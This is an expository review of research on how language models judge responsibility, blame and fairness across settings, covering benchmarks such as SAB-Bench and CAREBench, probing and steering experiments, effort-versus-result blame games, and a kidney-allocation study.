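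Thirty-six vignettes are too few for a firm answer. Suppose rewording alone gives ratings a standard deviation of half a step on the three-step scale. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between two settings would then extend about 0.4 steps either way across all outcomes, and more than 0.8 steps for betrayal alone. With 30 rewordings of each betrayal vignette instead of three, the interval would shrink to about 0.25 steps either way. A finer scale would also help, because a model that answers "very responsible" for both Peter and Brenda may still blame one of them more.

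The researcher would also need forward versions of the climate and cybersecurity stories, with all four outcomes and no stated appraisals. Even then, each setting would have only one story, too few to support a claim about relationships or business in general.

### How well the stories match

A gap between these stories would also be hard to interpret, because they differ in more than their setting.

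| Setting | Both keep the agreement | One breaks it | Both break it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game show | $5,000 each | $10,000 for the one who steals, nothing for the other | Nothing for either |
| Business | $5 million each | $10 million for the one who competes, nothing for the other | A price war and no profit |
| Relationship | A strong relationship and eventually marriage | The ghoster "avoids responsibility" and keeps options open, while the other wastes time and misses out on a connection | Both waste time and miss out |

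In the game show and the business deal, a person who breaks the agreement doubles his money. In the relationship story, it is unclear whether Brenda gains by ghosting Kelvin. She keeps her options open but gives up the marriage she had said she hoped for. Peter's motive is obvious, but readers have to infer Brenda's. If she prefers the marriage, the story is not a prisoner's dilemma, because neither of them has a reason to leave while the other stays.

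The phrase "avoids responsibility" is also a problem. It describes the ghoster as escaping a commitment, but the questions that follow are about how responsible each character was for the outcome. The phrase could lead a model to call Brenda more responsible, because it sounds like criticism, or less responsible, because she is described as avoiding responsibility. The other two stories contain nothing similar.

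The promises differ too. John and Bill "state firmly" that they will split the money, while Kelvin and Brenda will only "hopefully" get married. The game show's rules allow stealing, and viewers expect some players to bluff. The person who may betray the main character is a man in the game show and the business deal but a woman in the relationship story, so a harsher rating for Brenda might reflect her sex. The instructions also vary, with the game-show prompt calling for an answer from John's perspective and the other two for the "most accurate" option.

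The stories also differ in length. In the *backward task*, which covers all five settings, the game-show prompts average 151.2 words and the climate prompts 89.2. The cybersecurity prompts are listed with a mean of 151.2 words and a maximum of 100, which cannot both be right. The mean is the same as for the game show, so it is probably a copying error. The error does not affect the results, but it leaves the length of the cybersecurity prompts unknown, and Yeo and Jaidka do not print the climate or cybersecurity story.

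### What people infer from a broken promise

The game-show story comes from *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind* (Houlihan, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2023), which studied how people predict the feelings of contestants on the British programme *Golden Balls*. Players on the show promised to split a jackpot, then chose in secret whether to do so, and about half cooperated. The researchers invented games with different jackpots and choices, and asked people online to judge what a player wanted and to predict 20 emotions, including joy, relief, guilt and envy.

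They then built a computer model of the observer. It assumes that a player weighs three things: winning money, not ending up with more than the other player, and not ending up with less. Call these weights *m*, *a* and *d*, and let *p* be the player's estimate of the chance that the other will split. The full model also includes reputation, prior expectations about winnings, and a logarithm that makes each extra dollar count for less. Without those parts, and with a $10,000 jackpot counted in thousands, the two choices have these expected values:

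**split = 5pm − 10(1 − p)d**

**steal = p(10m − 10a)**

If the other player splits, the player gets 5 by splitting and 10 by stealing. Stealing also puts him 10 ahead, which makes it less attractive the more he dislikes taking more than his share. If the other player steals, he gets nothing either way, but splitting leaves him 10 behind. Splitting is therefore the better choice when 10pa is greater than 5pm + 10(1 − p)d.

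This lets us infer a player's motives from his choice. A player may steal because he cares a lot about money, cares little about fairness to the other player, or expects the other to steal and strongly dislikes losing out. People made similar inferences. They judged that a player who split cared less about money than one who stole, was more reluctant to take an unequal share, and worried less about ending up behind.

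Breaking an agreement out of greed deserves a different amount of blame from breaking it out of fear of betrayal. If a model assumes that rival chief executives expect betrayal but engaged couples do not, it may judge Peter's choice to be defensive and Brenda's to be callous.

Houlihan and colleagues found that money alone could not explain the emotions people predicted, and that inferred social preferences mattered for nearly all 20 emotions. When one player split and the other stole, for example, people expected disappointment, envy and contempt. This makes Yeo and Jaidka's criticism that the models confuse anger with disappointment less convincing, because people also expect disappointment after a betrayal, and Yeo and Jaidka's own list of predicted emotions includes it.

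The human study, however, does not supply a standard for accountability. Houlihan and colleagues calculated appraisals from the inferred motives, for instance by comparing what a player got with what he would have got if the other player had chosen differently. They did not test whether telling people whom a player held responsible changed the anger they predicted. They also studied only the game show, so their results do not show whether people would treat a contestant, a chief executive and a fiancée alike.

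### Working backwards from an emotion

In the backward task, the prompt describes the agreement and then gives only an emotional reaction, for example that Alex felt very angry when both men revealed their decisions. The model has to infer what each man chose, how responsible Alex considers himself and Peter, whether he thinks the outcome is fair, and whether it met his goals. There are 150 prompts, 30 for each of the five settings.

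When the character was angry, disappointed or regretful, the models mostly inferred that he had kept the agreement and the other had broken it. They rarely concluded that both had broken it, although the loss is just as large in that case. This pattern agrees with theory for anger but is one-sided for disappointment, which theory also predicts when both break their word.

People may do no better at inferring events from feelings. In *Reasoning about the antecedents of emotions*, an earlier study from Houlihan's group, observers saw players' expressions in a high-stakes televised game and were "remarkably poor" at working out what had happened to the players. The comparison is loose, since a face is harder to read than the words "very angry".

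The models did better at judging whether the outcome had met the character's goals. On this question, o3-mini's ratings for joy and anger differed by 2.0 points, the full range of a three-point scale. The models had more difficulty with responsibility. Llama 3.1's ratings did not differ significantly between the six emotions, either for the other person's responsibility (F(5, 144) = 1.14) or for the character's own (F(5, 144) = 1.78). The ratings from Gemma, Mistral and o3-mini did differ, but Yeo and Jaidka found that these models still failed to pair emotions reliably with the right kind of accountability.

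A faulty question may have contributed. In the printed questionnaire, the options for the character's own responsibility are "mainly", "slightly" and "very" responsible, without the "not responsible" option that the forward task includes. If the models saw this version, none of them could rate an angry Alex as not responsible. The question about the other person has the correct options, so the error cannot explain why Llama's ratings of the other person's responsibility were also flat.

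These tests also pool the settings, since subtracting 144 from 150 leaves six groups, one for each emotion. Only the backward task covers climate and cybersecurity, and its published results include no separate figure for either.

### Newer models and real events

The more recent *CAREBench* (Sun, Gross and colleagues, 2026) tests stronger models on responsibility but does not compare areas of life. It uses 1,000 accounts of real emotional events, written by people in Britain and the United States who also rated their own appraisals on 22 statements. For half of the accounts, five other people read the story and tried to predict the writer's ratings. Six models did this for all 1,000 accounts.

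The table shows the average error for the four statements about accountability, as a fraction of the scale. Lower is better.

| Statement | Human observers | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.2 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I am responsible for this situation" | 0.389 | 0.323 | 0.341 | 0.462 |
| "Someone else is responsible for this situation" | 0.402 | 0.393 | 0.451 | 0.454 |
| "This situation was caused intentionally" | 0.405 | 0.332 | 0.431 | 0.427 |
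| "This situation is fair and deserved" | 0.355 | 0.344 | 0.348 | 0.351 |

The three models and people perform almost equally on fairness. The models differ more on responsibility, where Llama, which Yeo and Jaidka had also tested, does worse than people on both statements. This fits Yeo and Jaidka's finding that models handle fairness more easily than accountability. GPT-5.2 is better than people at predicting whether writers held themselves responsible but worse at predicting whether they held someone else responsible, so larger models still have some difficulty with responsibility.

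An error of 0.45 is large. It equals about 1.8 points on a five-point scale, nearly the distance between "somewhat agree" and "somewhat disagree". Human observers make errors nearly as large, which suggests that the accounts often leave unclear whom the writer blamed. The comparison may also favour the models, because an individual reader's unusual opinions add to the error, whereas a model that always gives a typical answer avoids the largest errors.

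Sun and colleagues then gave models the writer's own explanation of who was responsible, which improved the accountability ratings from most of the open-weight models tested this way. But when models first wrote their own explanations of all the main appraisals, their predictions generally got worse. Claude's overall error rose by 0.017 and GPT-5.2's by 0.011.

*Too Categorical to be Human* (2026) describes the benchmark CoRE, which, like the backward task, starts from a named emotion. Eight models and 72 Americans were asked to imagine everyday situations in which they felt a given emotion, such as guilt or anger, and to rate each one on 17 appraisals, including their own responsibility, another's responsibility, fairness and feeling cheated. The 270 situations covered 15 emotions, and the models included recent ones such as GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash.

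For a given emotion, the models' ratings varied less across situations than people's did, and they differed more between emotions. Using only the 17 ratings, a simple classifier scored 0.63 to 0.80 out of 1 at identifying the emotion for models, and 0.26 for people. Models also agreed with each other more than groups of people did. The pattern weakened but persisted when the prompt left out the name of the emotion, and it strengthened when the researchers asked about another person's appraisals, as Yeo and Jaidka did.

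Llama 3.1's judgement of who was responsible barely changed with the emotion, while the newer models' judgements may depend on it too much. A model with a fixed idea of anger might conclude that someone else was responsible whether the angry person was describing a husband or a supplier. It would look consistent across domains because it made too little use of the details in either story. *Too Categorical to be Human* does not establish this for responsibility, since its main measures combine all 17 appraisals, and it does not group the situations by area of life.

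### Blame for emissions and data loss

Very few studies have tested how models apportion responsibility for emissions, and none appear to have done so for a data breach. In UBC Magazine's *Is artificial intelligence bad for the environment?*, Hamish van der Ven describes the closest work on climate, in which he and students at the University of British Columbia asked four chatbots about the causes, consequences and solutions of nine environmental problems. The chatbots were far more likely to blame governments than businesses or financial organisations.

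Van der Ven considers this a bias that hides the accountability of powerful companies. It could be, but the difference alone does not prove it. Governments set the rules for pollution, so a model might have a reason to name them more often. Counting whom a chatbot mentions also does not measure how much blame it assigns. And because the study compares types of actor within one domain, it cannot show whether a model would judge a government that broke a climate pledge more harshly than a company that broke a contract.

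The user's identity may also affect a model's judgements. In *Greener Than Humans?*, Kunkel, Hartwig and colleagues (2026) gave 31 models questions from a German survey of environmental attitudes. Nineteen scored higher than the average German on both emotional concern for the environment and beliefs about it. When the researchers added statements such as "I am a CFO" to the prompts for a subset of the models, the answers shifted towards views such a user might hold. The questions were about attitudes, not blame, but if judgements of blame shift in the same way, a comparison of climate with business would have to keep the user's identity the same in both.

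The nearest match for cybersecurity comes from *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), in which human mock jurors judged a case about a shop owner and a restaurant owner who shared a server. The shop owner set up the account and did not label the files clearly. The server provider twice advised the shop owner about labels and free backups. An AI system treated ordering and delivery data more than a week old as no longer important and deleted it without asking. The shop owner lost $100,000.

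This story concerns data loss, not a security breach, because nobody breaks into anything. It is useful because it states facts that Yeo and Jaidka's stories leave readers to infer. The shop owner did not intend the loss but could have prevented it, and the restaurant owner had made no promise to protect the data. The restaurant owner and Peter, from the broken-agreement story, both play a part in another man's loss, but only Peter had made a promise, so a model would have good reason to blame him more.

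## Responsibility and blame across accidents, workplaces and chains of command

The characters in Yeo and Jaidka's stories are equals who make each other the same promise. When something goes wrong at work, in a laboratory or in an army, the people involved usually have different duties, and some may be following orders. In October 2026, Yu and colleagues published SAB-Bench, a test of responsibility and blame that includes such cases. Models score much better on some kinds of case than on others, but these gaps have several explanations besides the models applying different standards.

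### The stories and the expert labels

SAB-Bench has 7,639 questions, of which 4,776 are about vignettes modelled on classic examples from research on blame. The vignettes cover eight types of event: a traffic accident, an allergic reaction, a drowning, a laboratory accident, a mistake at a company, a child's mistake, a shooting and a military strike. The other 2,863 questions are about real conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. One language model rewrote the posts as short, neutral stories with invented names, and another checked the results. Every story has a Chinese and an English version.

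The vignettes also differ in how the people are related. In *general* cases, nobody is answerable for anyone else's conduct, as when a car on a driving test hits a cyclist. In *supervisor* cases, which Yu and colleagues call vicarious blame, one person oversees another, as a professor oversees a graduate student. In *chains of command*, a superior gives an order and a subordinate carries it out.

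Within each event, Yu and colleagues varied some of five factors from attribution theory, and people's roles determined the rest. In general cases, they varied whether each of three people acted deliberately and whether each could foresee the harm. These six yes-or-no facts give 2⁶ = 64 versions of each event. In chains of command, they varied who knew about the danger and who could have prevented the harm.

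Two social psychologists, who did not know which facts the researchers had varied, then separately answered every question with no, low, medium or high. They agreed on 86.8% of the original 8,800 questions, and Yu and colleagues dropped the others so that each remaining question had a clear answer. Most of the disputed vignette questions were about laboratory accidents. That setting lost 37% of its questions, falling from 1,024 to 645, while the other seven event types together lost only 4%. A model's score on laboratory accidents therefore comes from the easier questions and would not fall if the model were erratic on the harder ones.

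### The artillery exercise

In one vignette, a general orders a strike during an artillery exercise and lets a platoon leader choose between two abandoned buildings, A and B. The general does not know that workers are cleaning inside A, but the platoon leader and the soldier under him do. The platoon leader orders a strike on A, which injures the workers. How responsible is each of the three, and how much blame does each deserve?

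The five factors apply roughly as follows.

| Factor | General | Platoon leader | Soldier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intention | Ordered a strike deliberately | Chose A deliberately | Carried out the strike deliberately |
| Voluntariness | Free to choose | Free to choose either building | Under orders |
| Foreknowledge | Did not know about the workers | Knew | Knew |
| Control | Could have had the buildings checked | Could have chosen B | Could have objected |
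| Obligation | Had a duty to supervise the exercise safely | Had a duty to choose a safe target | Had at most a duty to warn |

The platoon leader is the easiest to judge, because every factor counts against him. The general and the soldier are harder to rank. Someone who cares most about what each person knew will blame the soldier more, while someone who cares most about rank and duty will blame the general more. The general could also be responsible without deserving much blame, because he did not know about the workers.

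The same story can be set in a workplace. Suppose the director of a demolition company tells a site manager to knock down either of two abandoned buildings. The manager and the machine operator know that workers are cleaning inside one of the buildings, but the director does not. The manager chooses that building. The injuries, knowledge and choices are the same as in the artillery story. If a model blames the soldier less than the machine operator, the most plausible justification is that disobeying an order can be a crime for a soldier, while an employee who disobeys will usually only lose their job. This would not justify blaming the general less than the director, because neither of them was under orders.

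### Results by relation

On average, the models matched the experts' labels on 43.1% of responsibility questions and 39.8% of blame questions. The best model overall, Grok-4.3, scored 58.0%. Larger open models generally did better than smaller ones. Most of the commercial models were their companies' smaller, cheaper versions, so the strongest current models might score higher.

The table shows GPT-5-mini's percentage accuracy, averaged over four wordings of the instructions. Each figure appears beside the score for always answering with the most common label in the vignettes or in the Reddit cases.

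| Type of case | Responsibility: GPT-5-mini | Responsibility: same answer | Blame: GPT-5-mini | Blame: same answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 55.9 | 34.9 | 44.7 | 26.0 |
| Supervisor | 51.9 | 60.2 | 66.6 | 29.0 |
| Chain of command | 46.2 | 34.5 | 44.7 | 32.2 |
| Reddit | 61.9 | 51.2 | 49.4 | 44.1 |

GPT-5-mini agrees with the experts about responsibility most often on Reddit conflicts and least often on chains of command, but for blame it does best on supervisor cases. Because its best domain differs between the two judgements, the responsibility results may not be enough to show that it has a sound standard for everyday quarrels and a poor one for armies.

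A program that answers "high" to every question about responsibility scores 60.2% on supervisor cases and 34.9% on general ones, even though it treats everyone alike. The 25-point gap exists only because the experts chose the label "high" more often in supervisor cases. None of the 32 models beat this program on supervisor responsibility. GPT-5-mini compares best with the program on general cases, where it scores 21 points higher, and worst on supervisor cases, where it scores 8 points lower.

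The pattern also differs between models. Grok-4.3 matched the experts' blame labels on 62.0% of chains of command but only 46.1% of supervisor cases, while GPT-5-mini did better on supervisor cases than on chains of command. These scores don't measure whether a model was too harsh or too lenient when it disagreed with the experts, so a model with equal accuracy in every domain could still be too harsh on soldiers and too lenient on interns.

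Yu and colleagues also compared how models and experts ranked the people within each vignette, using a rank correlation that is 1 when the two orders are the same and −1 when they are opposite. This measure is coarse for supervisor cases because there are only two people to rank. Each vignette can score only 1, −1 or, if there is a tie, apparently 0, since a program that gives everyone the same label averages exactly 0. GPT-5-mini averaged 0.33 for supervisor responsibility. It could have ranked the pair correctly in a third of the vignettes and tied them in the rest, or ranked them correctly in two thirds and held the wrong person more responsible in the other third.

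The experts may not have used one simple rule for all relations either. Yu and colleagues wrote a program that calculates a label directly from the five factors. Its responsibility rankings had an average correlation with the experts' of 0.47 in general cases but −0.25 in supervisor cases, where it reversed the experts' order of the two people more often than it matched it. Perhaps the experts gave a supervisor's duty more weight than the program did. The program is also crude, since it treats any factor without a recorded value as absent.

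### Separating the event from the relation

Most events in SAB-Bench occur with only one relation, so a difference between relations may really be a difference between events.

| Event | General | Supervisor | Chain of command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | An employee's mistake loses a critical document | An intern makes a mistake | An accident follows a superior's order |
| Laboratory | A careless student scalds a classmate | A graduate student makes a mistake in an experiment | None |
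| Traffic, allergy, drowning | Yes | None | None |
| Family | None | Yes | None |
| Shooting, military strike | None | None | Yes |

A low score on chains of command might be due to the orders, or to the violence in two of the three events. Researchers could use the company stories to separate these explanations, because those stories occur with all three relations. The stories currently describe different mishaps, so researchers would need to use the same mishap in each. For example, the company could lose the same document through a mistake by one of three colleagues, by an intern with a supervisor, or by an employee whom a manager had told to clear out the archive. Any remaining difference could then be due to the relation.

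A difference between relations is often justified, however, because a supervisor has duties that a colleague lacks. To test consistency across domains, researchers should keep the relation the same and change the event. Chains of command suit this best because the company, shooting and military stories each have three people, 24 versions and the same two varying factors. Researchers could compare the labels a model gives to people at the same level of the chain, with the same knowledge and control, without using the experts' labels. They would still need to make the harms equal, as in the demolition example, and write more than one story for each setting. Yu and colleagues report their results by relation and by factor, not by event, but their data are public.

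### Looking for the factors inside a model

Two models can give the same label for different reasons. One may blame the platoon leader because he knew about the workers, and the other because stories about armies often end with a guilty officer. Yu and colleagues therefore also looked for the five factors in the models' internal calculations.

A language model processes text in pieces called tokens, which are words or parts of words. The calculation runs through a series of layers, and after each layer the model holds a long list of numbers for each token, called a *hidden state*. A *linear probe* is a simple formula for reading a fact from such a list. It multiplies every number by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

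**P(factor is present) = σ(w · z + b)**

Here *z* is the hidden state, *w* is the list of weights, *b* is a constant, and σ is a function that converts any number into one between 0 and 1. To make a probe for intention, researchers adjust *w* and *b* until the probabilities fit a set of stories in which they already know whether the person acted deliberately. If the formula then works on new stories, the hidden states contain information about intention. One reason to keep the formula simple is that a more complex probe might learn to work out the answer itself instead of finding it in the hidden state (*Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, 2026).

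Yu and colleagues trained probes for all five factors on five open models. The models were small by current standards, with about 1 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Each model reasoned in writing before giving its label, and the researchers took the hidden state from just before the label.

For the vignettes, they trained each probe on seven types of event and tested it on the eighth. For example, a probe might be trained to detect intention in traffic accidents, drownings and other events, then tested on a military strike. This is the part of the study closest to a comparison of domains. If the probe succeeds, the model represents intention similarly in both settings, which it would need to do to apply a single rule about intention to both.

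The researchers measured success by balanced accuracy, the average of a probe's hit rates when a factor is present and when it is absent. Guessing would score 50%. Intention and obligation were the easiest factors to read, with scores close to 90% in the three larger models. Foreknowledge was harder, especially in the two smallest models, and the results for voluntariness and control varied by model. Most of this information was available before the models began their written reasoning. The average score across factors, layers and models was 73.8% at the end of the question, compared with 71.1% just before the label.

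The main plots pool the vignettes with the Reddit cases, so these figures do not measure how well the probes handled new types of event. Yu and colleagues split the Reddit stories at random, so a probe could be trained and tested on very similar quarrels. A score near 90% could combine excellent results on Reddit with mediocre ones on unfamiliar events.

Pooling can also raise a score by itself. Suppose there are 100 Reddit cases, 90 of them with deliberate acts, and 100 vignettes, 50 of them with deliberate acts. One probe labels every Reddit case "deliberate", and another labels the vignettes at random. Each has a balanced accuracy of 50% on its own cases. Together they correctly identify 115 of the 140 deliberate acts and 25 of the 60 others, which gives a balanced accuracy of 62%. Yu and colleagues trained their probes to give both labels equal weight, so such a large effect is unlikely,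 but a separate score for each event type would show whether pooling raised their results.

The result for obligation is harder to interpret because, in the vignettes, a person's role determines whether they have a duty to prevent the harm. A probe could do well on an unfamiliar event just by detecting who is in charge. Such a probe might label a professor as having a duty even in a story where someone else had taken over the laboratory for the day. Testing it on stories in which a supervisor has no duty, or a bystander has promised to help, would show whether it detects obligation or only authority.

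Yu and colleagues checked some simpler explanations. Probes trained on scrambled labels scored about 50%, as they should. Another check made predictions from short strings of letters in the stories, without a language model. Probes trained on the hidden states did better than this at most layers of the three larger models, but not consistently in the two smallest, where they may have detected little more than the stories' wording.

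Experiments on moral judgement show how easily such labels can mislead. In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) examined 14 models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. In each model, they found the ten attention heads (components that bring in information from earlier words) that most affected moral verdicts. They then tested the same heads on judgements about prudence, manners, taste and evidence. The heads accounted for the same share of the effect on these judgements as on moral ones (ratio 1.00, confidence interval 0.92 to 1.07). A different method picked out features that seemed to represent morality but responded mostly to the word "morally".

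By the same reasoning, a direction that predicts obligation in SAB-Bench may represent something broader than obligation. But the finding about attention heads also gives a modest reason to expect some consistency. If a model uses the same components to judge a theft, a rude remark and a risky shortcut, it probably doesn't have separate ones for judging companies and fiancés. It could still judge them differently if it assumed different facts about each.

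### Changing a judgement from the inside

A hidden state may contain information that the model never uses. To find out whether the factors affected the models' judgements, Yu and colleagues changed the hidden states and looked at the labels that followed:

**new state = old state ± 8v**

The direction *v* is a probe's weight vector, with what it shares with the other factors' weights removed, scaled to length 1. Adding 8*v* for intention makes the hidden state more like one for a deliberate act, and subtracting it has the opposite effect. If the model uses this information as attribution theory predicts, adding 8*v* should raise the responsibility and blame it assigns, and subtracting 8*v* should lower them.

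The researchers counted a question as a success only if the label moved the right way for every possible change. A "medium" label had to rise in one case and fall in the other, while a "high" label only had to fall. They compared the results with the original answer, a push of the same size in a random direction, and a push from a probe trained on scrambled labels. A factor passed if significantly more than half of the questions succeeded in all three comparisons.

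The researchers tested 50 combinations of five models, five factors and two kinds of judgement, blame and responsibility. When they made the change 60% of the way through the layers, 33 combinations passed, compared with six at 20% and nine at the last layer. Intention and obligation were the most reliable factors, passing for both judgements in all five models at 60% and 80%. Control had the fewest passes. In the Qwen models, foreknowledge passed for responsibility but not for blame, which is surprising because people usually blame someone less for a harm that person could not have foreseen. A failure means only that there was too little evidence of an effect. Some passes are less certain than they look because the test treated questions about the same story as independent.

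The method comes from earlier work on emotion. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models* (2025) strengthened a model's representation of a character's own agency, and the emotion the model inferred changed from sadness to guilt, as appraisal theory predicts. This is a more direct link between accountability and emotion than Yeo and Jaidka found when they stated in words who was responsible.

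Sauter and Schirmer averaged the difference between Llama 3.1 8B's hidden states for plain dilemmas and for versions that, for example, replaced a stranger with a family member. Subtracting enough of this difference from the hidden states cancelled the model's shift towards breaking the rule, and adding it made the shift larger. Performance on other tests fell by 1 to 3 percentage points. Developers could use a similar method to make a model respond less to a story's setting, but this would be harmful if it also removed justified responses, such as recognising a parent's duty to a child.

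None of these experiments shows whether a factor has the same influence in every domain. Researchers could use SAB-Bench to test this by pushing the hidden state the same amount towards "deliberate" in each of the eight event types and comparing how far the blame labels move. If blame rose by a whole step in the company stories and not at all in the military ones, the model would be weighting intention differently in the two domains. The starting labels would have to be below "high" so that they had room to rise.

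### Blame for effort and blame for results

When two people both try to prevent a failure, one may try harder while the other achieves more, and the five factors do not distinguish between the two people. In *Language models assign responsibility based on actual rather than counterfactual contributions*, Xiang, Bigelow and colleagues compared how models and people judge such cases, using an invented game show in which two contestants try to lift a box. Each contestant has a strength from 1 to 10, and their effort is the percentage of that strength they use. The force they exert is their strength multiplied by their effort. The contestants lift the box if their combined force at least equals its weight.

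Suppose Ann has a strength of 10 and uses 30% of it, while Ben has a strength of 5 and uses 60%. Each exerts a force of 3, and they fail to lift a box that weighs 8. Who is more to blame?

If blame depends on force, Ann and Ben are equally to blame. If it depends on effort, Ann deserves more, because she held back 70% of her strength and Ben held back only 40%. In a third, *counterfactual* approach, blame depends on what would have happened if one of them had tried harder. Ann could have lifted the box by raising her effort to 50% or more. Counting in steps of one percentage point, that is 51 of her 70 higher levels of effort, a chance of 0.73. Ben would have had to use all of his strength, which is one of his 40 higher levels, a chance of 0.025. Ann's blame is the average of the chance that she could have changed the outcome and the chance that Ben could not.

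| Basis for blame | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Force | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Effort | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Counterfactual | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| Average of effort and counterfactual | 0.78 | 0.27 |

The average in the last row fitted people's judgements best, with a correlation of 0.92 for failures and 0.90 for successes. Xiang and colleagues gave the same 55 cases to GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and GPT-4, which rated each contestant's blame or credit from 0 to 10. Force best explained the models' ratings overall. When two contestants exerted equal force, the models assigned them about equal blame, while people put more blame on the stronger one, who had tried less. When both tried equally hard and failed, people blamed them about equally, but the models assigned more blame to the weaker one, in effect for a lack of strength, which a person cannot change during a game.

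*Actual or counterfactual?*, a 2025 follow-up by the same group, tested ten models from three companies. Force again best explained most models' ratings, and larger models' ratings were closer to people's. Models differed from people mainly when rating failures. GPT-4's ratings in the original study correlated with people's at 0.90 for successes but only 0.46 for failures, and the correlations for GPT-4o-mini were 0.89 and −0.11.

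The results for successes are weak evidence that models rely on force, because the combined rule that best describes people fitted Llama 3.1 405B slightly better than force did (0.82 against 0.79). For failures, force fitted clearly better than the combined rule (0.62 against 0.38). One small model, Qwen2.5-7B, gave more blame to contestants who had exerted *more* force, with a correlation of −0.78 between its ratings and the force rule. It may have taken "blame" to mean involvement in the outcome. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may judge effort differently.

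Models also judge their own part in failures differently from how people judge theirs. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026) paired 800 agents, all running on Llama 3.3 70B, in a foraging game that 764 people had already played. Each player chose one of nine locations, and locations further out offered more food but a greater risk of a predator attack. The midpoint of the two choices determined what happened to both players. Each player then divided the credit for a harvest, or the blame for an attack, between themselves and their partner on a scale from 0 to 1.

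Both people and agents took more credit for harvests than blame for attacks, but the difference was larger for people (0.081) than for agents (0.031). After an attack, people accepted 0.066 more of the blame, and agents 0.036 more, for each step by which their choice had been riskier than their partner's. After a harvest, this difference in risk affected the credit agents took slightly more than the credit people took. Okada and colleagues had instructed the agents to be cautious, neutral or risk-seeking, which may have made them less responsive to their partners than people are.

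The box-lifting and foraging experiments each use a single game, so they cannot compare domains. They do suggest that a model could judge domains differently just because the stories give different information. A story about a sales team usually gives each person's sales, whereas a story about a marriage is more likely to describe how hard each partner tried. A model that relies on results when a story states them, and on effort when it does not, would put more blame on a salesman who worked every weekend and sold nothing than on a husband who tried just as hard to save his marriage and failed. Researchers could test this by stating both the effort and the result in each story.

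## From responsibility to fair treatment in three medical settings

People's judgements of responsibility often affect how they treat someone. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) gave models stories in which two patients need the same treatment and only one can have it. Patient A has no history of unhealthy behaviour, while Patient B has smoked, drunk heavily, used drugs or eaten badly. Most models held Patient B responsible for this behaviour but still chose between the two patients at random. The experiment also compared three medical settings: a kidney transplant, a treatment for lung cancer and a hip replacement.

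### Two patients and one kidney

Most of the stories are about a kidney transplant. The patient who does not get the kidney stays on dialysis and will probably die within a year. Hosseini and colleagues adapted the stories from an earlier survey and used them in two formats. The human answers come from the same survey.

In the first format, Patient A has already been chosen for the transplant because of Patient B's behaviour. Patient B either stopped or continued this behaviour after the diagnosis. The model rates from 1 to 5 how responsible Patient B is for the behaviour, for the kidney failure and for missing out on the transplant.

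In the second format, the model makes the decision by choosing Patient A, Patient B or a random selection. Patient B has stopped the behaviour, and a doctor expects both patients to have the same recovery and life expectancy. This removes the medical reasons to prefer Patient A, so the patients differ only in Patient B's past behaviour. The model also rates from 1 to 7 how far it agrees with four statements: that deciding on the basis of Patient B's behaviour would be unfair, that Patient B was responsible for the behaviour, that Patient B was responsible for the kidney failure, and that missing out would be Patient B's own fault.

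The 12 models included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Seven ran both with and without "thinking", in which a model reasons in writing before it answers. This made 19 configurations, and each responded to every version of the stories ten times.

### Holding a patient responsible without acting on it

In the first format, models and people gave similar ratings. The ratings from configurations with thinking, labelled "reasoning models" in the table, were especially close to people's.

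| Patient B is responsible for | People | Reasoning models | Non-reasoning models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The behaviour | 4.42 | 4.41 | 4.45 |
| The kidney failure | 3.94 | 3.91 | 3.66 |
| Missing out on the transplant | 3.56 | 3.55 | 3.23 |

Across all 19 configurations, the average responsibility rating for the behaviour was 4.43. Models also judged a patient who had stopped much as people did. Stopping hardly changed ratings of responsibility for the behaviour, but it lowered ratings of responsibility for missing out by 0.89 points among models and 0.79 among people.

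People and models made very different decisions. In the second format, 67.6% of people gave the kidney to Patient A, 3.2% gave it to Patient B, and the rest chose at random. Reasoning models chose Patient A 9.4% of the time and non-reasoning models 24.7%. Across all models, 82.6% of trials ended in a random choice. Models also gave an average agreement rating of 5.6 out of 7 to the statement that deciding on the basis of Patient B's behaviour would be unfair, while people were close to neutral at 3.9.

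Llama 4 Scout and GPT-5.4-mini were exceptions. Llama 4 Scout chose Patient A almost every time and never chose at random, which makes it harsher than people. GPT-5.4-mini came closest to the human pattern but gave the kidney to Patient B in about 20% of trials, which is hard to explain on any view of fairness.

The agreement on behaviour is not very surprising, because few people would deny that smokers are responsible for their own smoking. It also comes from the first format, where the model has no decision to make. A better comparison uses the second format when Patient B knew the risks. Models then rated responsibility at 6.38 for the behaviour and 5.07 for the kidney failure, while people's averages across all versions were 5.95 and 5.17. Models still gave the kidney to Patient A in only 24.2% of these trials, so the gap remains even when they hold the patient about as responsible as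 people do.

Asking about "fault" instead of whether patients were "responsible" seems to have had little effect on the models' ratings, although Hosseini and colleagues also conclude that the word "fault" lowers them. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average rating falls from 0.59 for responsibility for missing out to 0.32 for fault, but the fault question was only about patients who had stopped, some of whom had not known the risks. Responsibility averages 0.48 among patients who had stopped, and fault averages 0.47 among those who had stopped and had known the risks.

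Holding patients responsible for their illness is consistent with thinking they deserve an equal chance of treatment. An ambulance crew can believe that a driver caused his own injuries without treating him last. Hosseini and colleagues therefore distinguish their result from the *value-action gap*, in which a model's choices depart from the values it states. In *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026), for example, the values that models declared in a questionnaire correlated at only 0.32 with the values behind their choices in scenarios. The correlation for people was little higher, at 0.41. The models in the kidney study chose at random and called the alternative unfair, so their choices largely matched their stated view of fairness.

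### What the patient knew, and what thinking changed

The second format also varied what the patients knew. In one version, they knew that the behaviour could damage their kidneys. In another, they did not know but could easily have found out, and models treated them almost as if they had known. In a third, they had no easy way to find out, and the models' ratings changed sharply.

| Statement | Models: patients knew | Models: no easy access | Largest difference among people |
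|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding by behaviour is unfair | 5.30 | 6.21 | 0.14 |
| Responsible for the behaviour | 6.38 | 3.87 | 0.03 |
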